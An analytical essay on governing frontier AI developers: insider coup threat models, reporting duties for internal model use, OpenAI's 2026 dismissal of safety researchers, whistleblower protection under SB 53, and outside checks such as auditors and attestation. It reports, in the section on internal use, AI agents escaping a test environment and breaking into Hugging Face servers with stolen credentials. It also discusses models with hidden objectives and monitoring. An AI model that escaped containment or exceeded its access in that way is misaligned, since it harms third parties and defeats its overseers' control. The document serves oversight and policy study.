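Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader planning to seize power could remove safeguards first, but they argue that a leader can't remove all of them alone. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens that example, because the department excluded Anthropic and used other suppliers, so it didn't need to rewrite the terms.

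Their better reply is that many leaders would be opportunists, who wouldn't plan a coup but might take an easy chance at one. This is plausible, and ordinary insiders do seem to behave this way, since most of the hospital staff stopped prying after one email. But somebody who would attempt a coup probably has more in common with a person who steals weights for a foreign government than with hospital staff who pry.

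Misuse is also hard to tell from proper work. A researcher who studies how to detect secret loyalties has to train models that have them, and an employee who looks for flaws in the company's security may mean to fix them or to exploit them. Reviewing the logs afterward is too late if the culprit needs only one answer from the model, just as it is too late once the weights have been stolen. Logs also carry a legal risk, as OpenAI found when the New York Times obtained its users' chats, so a company's lawyers may not want detailed records of what its executives asked.

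The proposals also seem to conflict with RAND's security advice. RAND wants as few people as possible to have access to the weights, while Davidson and colleagues want many people, including employees, auditors and legislators from every major party, to have the strongest capabilities so that no small group has an advantage. Separating permission to use a model from permission to copy it would remove much of the conflict. A developer could let 500 people send prompts to its best model through an interface while only 20 could copy the weights. But any of the 500 could still misuse a model that is very good at hacking, and Davidson and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as weapons research, shouldn't be shared widely.

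Nobody knows how likely such a coup is. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and the AI they describe was far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. Models have improved a lot since then. Several companies now sell models of similar strength, which makes it harder for one of them to dominate, though outsiders can't easily see what unreleased models each company has. The rules would be worth having even without a coup, because a log that executives can't edit would also reveal an order to read a journalist's chats.

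### What companies must report about internal use

Developers use their strongest models before anyone else can. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Models can cause harm in that period. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task.

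California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight. They must also send a summary of any such assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect in January 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice also deal with internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues read all three as requiring developers to make and carry out plans for managing these risks, and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain.

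These duties leave out most misuse of data. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company would therefore not have to report training a model on old support chats or searching a journalist's conversations.

The company also writes the reports, so a regulator sees what the company chose to examine, but an outsider can notice when a promised report is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and hadn't done so. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking such a commitment can be illegal, though the complaint doesn't establish that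 OpenAI broke the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law, which it once opposed.

### Means, motive and opportunity

In April 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a reporting standard by Maheshwari and colleagues, designed so that one report could meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that that use was safe. The report would usually need to cover only the most capable or riskiest model.

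The standard covers both AI systems that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse them. The developer assesses each threat by its means, motive and opportunity. For example, an engineer has the means to build a cyberweapon if the model is good enough at hacking, a motive if a criminal group is paying, and an opportunity if nobody monitors the model's internal users. For an AI system, the motive would be some aim its developer didn't intend, and the opportunity might be a poorly isolated test environment.

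Harm requires motive, means and opportunity, so a developer can make its case by showing that any one of them is missing. This helps because the developer can rarely establish what an employee wants, but it can measure what a model is able to do, and it can restrict and record access. The approach works badly for executives, because they have the most opportunity of anyone and a report they review is unlikely to warn about them.

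Maheshwari and colleagues would send the indicators on insiders mainly to regulators, in confidence. Confidentiality makes sense because a public account of which staff the company doesn't monitor would help a thief. But it would also prevent journalists, researchers and customers from comparing companies. Some totals could safely be public, as the FBI's figures on its searches are.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

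A company that guards its information strictly can also stop its staff from warning anyone. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, were safety researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

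That expert was apparently Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had criticised Anthropic for weakening its security standard. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal to disappear.

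The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they said Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

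The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information it thinks the three shared, and they can't easily publish the material to prove it harmless. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but plenty of people use them out of habit, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous, since it found the recording device in its conference room at about the same time. Both accounts may be partly true if the researchers broke a rule about which channels to use while trying to make the company's models safer.

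On either account, OpenAI alone decided whether the researchers' use of its information fit the purpose for which they had it. OpenAI was also a party to the dispute, because METR was investigating it. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The researchers fear that the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Nobody has measured this, but the Hugging Face incident shows why it would matter. In a letter to OpenAI on 29 October, 20 House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that slower testing would delay the models' release. OpenAI later replayed the incident through new monitoring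 software, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay had the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that the employees' concern was justified.

The lawmakers wrote to OpenAI asking it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to answer by 13 November. Such a letter can embarrass a company but can't compel it to answer.

The dispute has precedents. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Later that year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. They gave few details (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). That made the letter less persuasive, but the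 signatories could hardly have given more if the agreements were as strict as they said.

### Whom the law protects

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, and may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They must not share a report with any officer or director it accuses, which is one of the few rules that account for wrongdoing by a developer's leaders.

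But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a billing engineer who discovers something alarming doesn't qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The law also limits who may receive the report. Staff can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists. The three OpenAI researchers may well have been covered employees, but SB 53 wouldn't protect them for giving METR or Greenblatt confidential information. The researchers say they told outsiders nothing confidential. If that is right, the dispute is over whether OpenAI had good grounds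 to dismiss them.

Lawmakers could widen the group of employees who may report, and add approved evaluators to those who may receive reports, provided they keep the material confidential. Letting any employee send confidential designs to anyone would be unreasonable, because it would also protect a spy with a plausible excuse. If a regulator can hold secret details that a company submits about its insiders, it can also hold those that an insider submits about the company.

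### Checks from outside

No outside body has both a full view of a developer and the power to stop it.

| Check | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Reports the company writes, and more once they investigate | Impose fines; in the EU, order a company to delete data or models | They usually learn of misuse late |
| Independent auditors | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Publish findings or alert the board | The company can end their access |
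| Courts | Documents and witnesses they call for | Issue orders the company must obey | Somebody has to sue, and cases take years |
| Boards | Almost anything they ask for | Replace the chief executive | They rely on managers to tell them what to ask about |
| Technical proof | Which software and weights ran on a machine | Withhold a key from unapproved software | It doesn't show what anyone wanted the model for |

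Independent auditors are the most promising option for detecting hidden changes to a model, but only if they have deep access to it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for an objective that its trainers had hidden. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only send the model prompts didn't. Many developers will hesitate to give auditors deep access, because each auditor who has it is one more insider. An auditor whom the company pays and can dismiss will also find it awkward to accuse its chief executive.

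A board can dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Davidson and colleagues want employees to keep their influence so that they can resist a leader, but OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring one back. Whether or not the board was right to remove him, the episode shows that a board's formal power is much weaker if the company can't function without the person it dismisses.

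Courts can obtain information that nobody else can. Much of what the public knows about how the Pentagon used Claude comes from Judge Lin's ruling. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, and people whose chats a company has quietly reused don't know they have grounds to sue.

Once technical proof is in place, it doesn't depend on anyone's good will, as long as somebody outside the company holds the cryptographic key or fingerprints used to check it. Remote attestation could show a regulator that a data centre ran only the approved model, but not whether an executive was using that model for the company's benefit or their own.

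The checks would work better together. A developer could send the access records of its executives and security staff to an independent auditor as they are created, so that nobody inside could edit them. The auditor would look for access that matched no assigned task and report it to the board, and to the regulator if the board did nothing. This would add little work, since executives rarely need to open a user's conversation or the weights file. A security team asked to read a journalist's chats would then know that someone outside the company could see it had done so.
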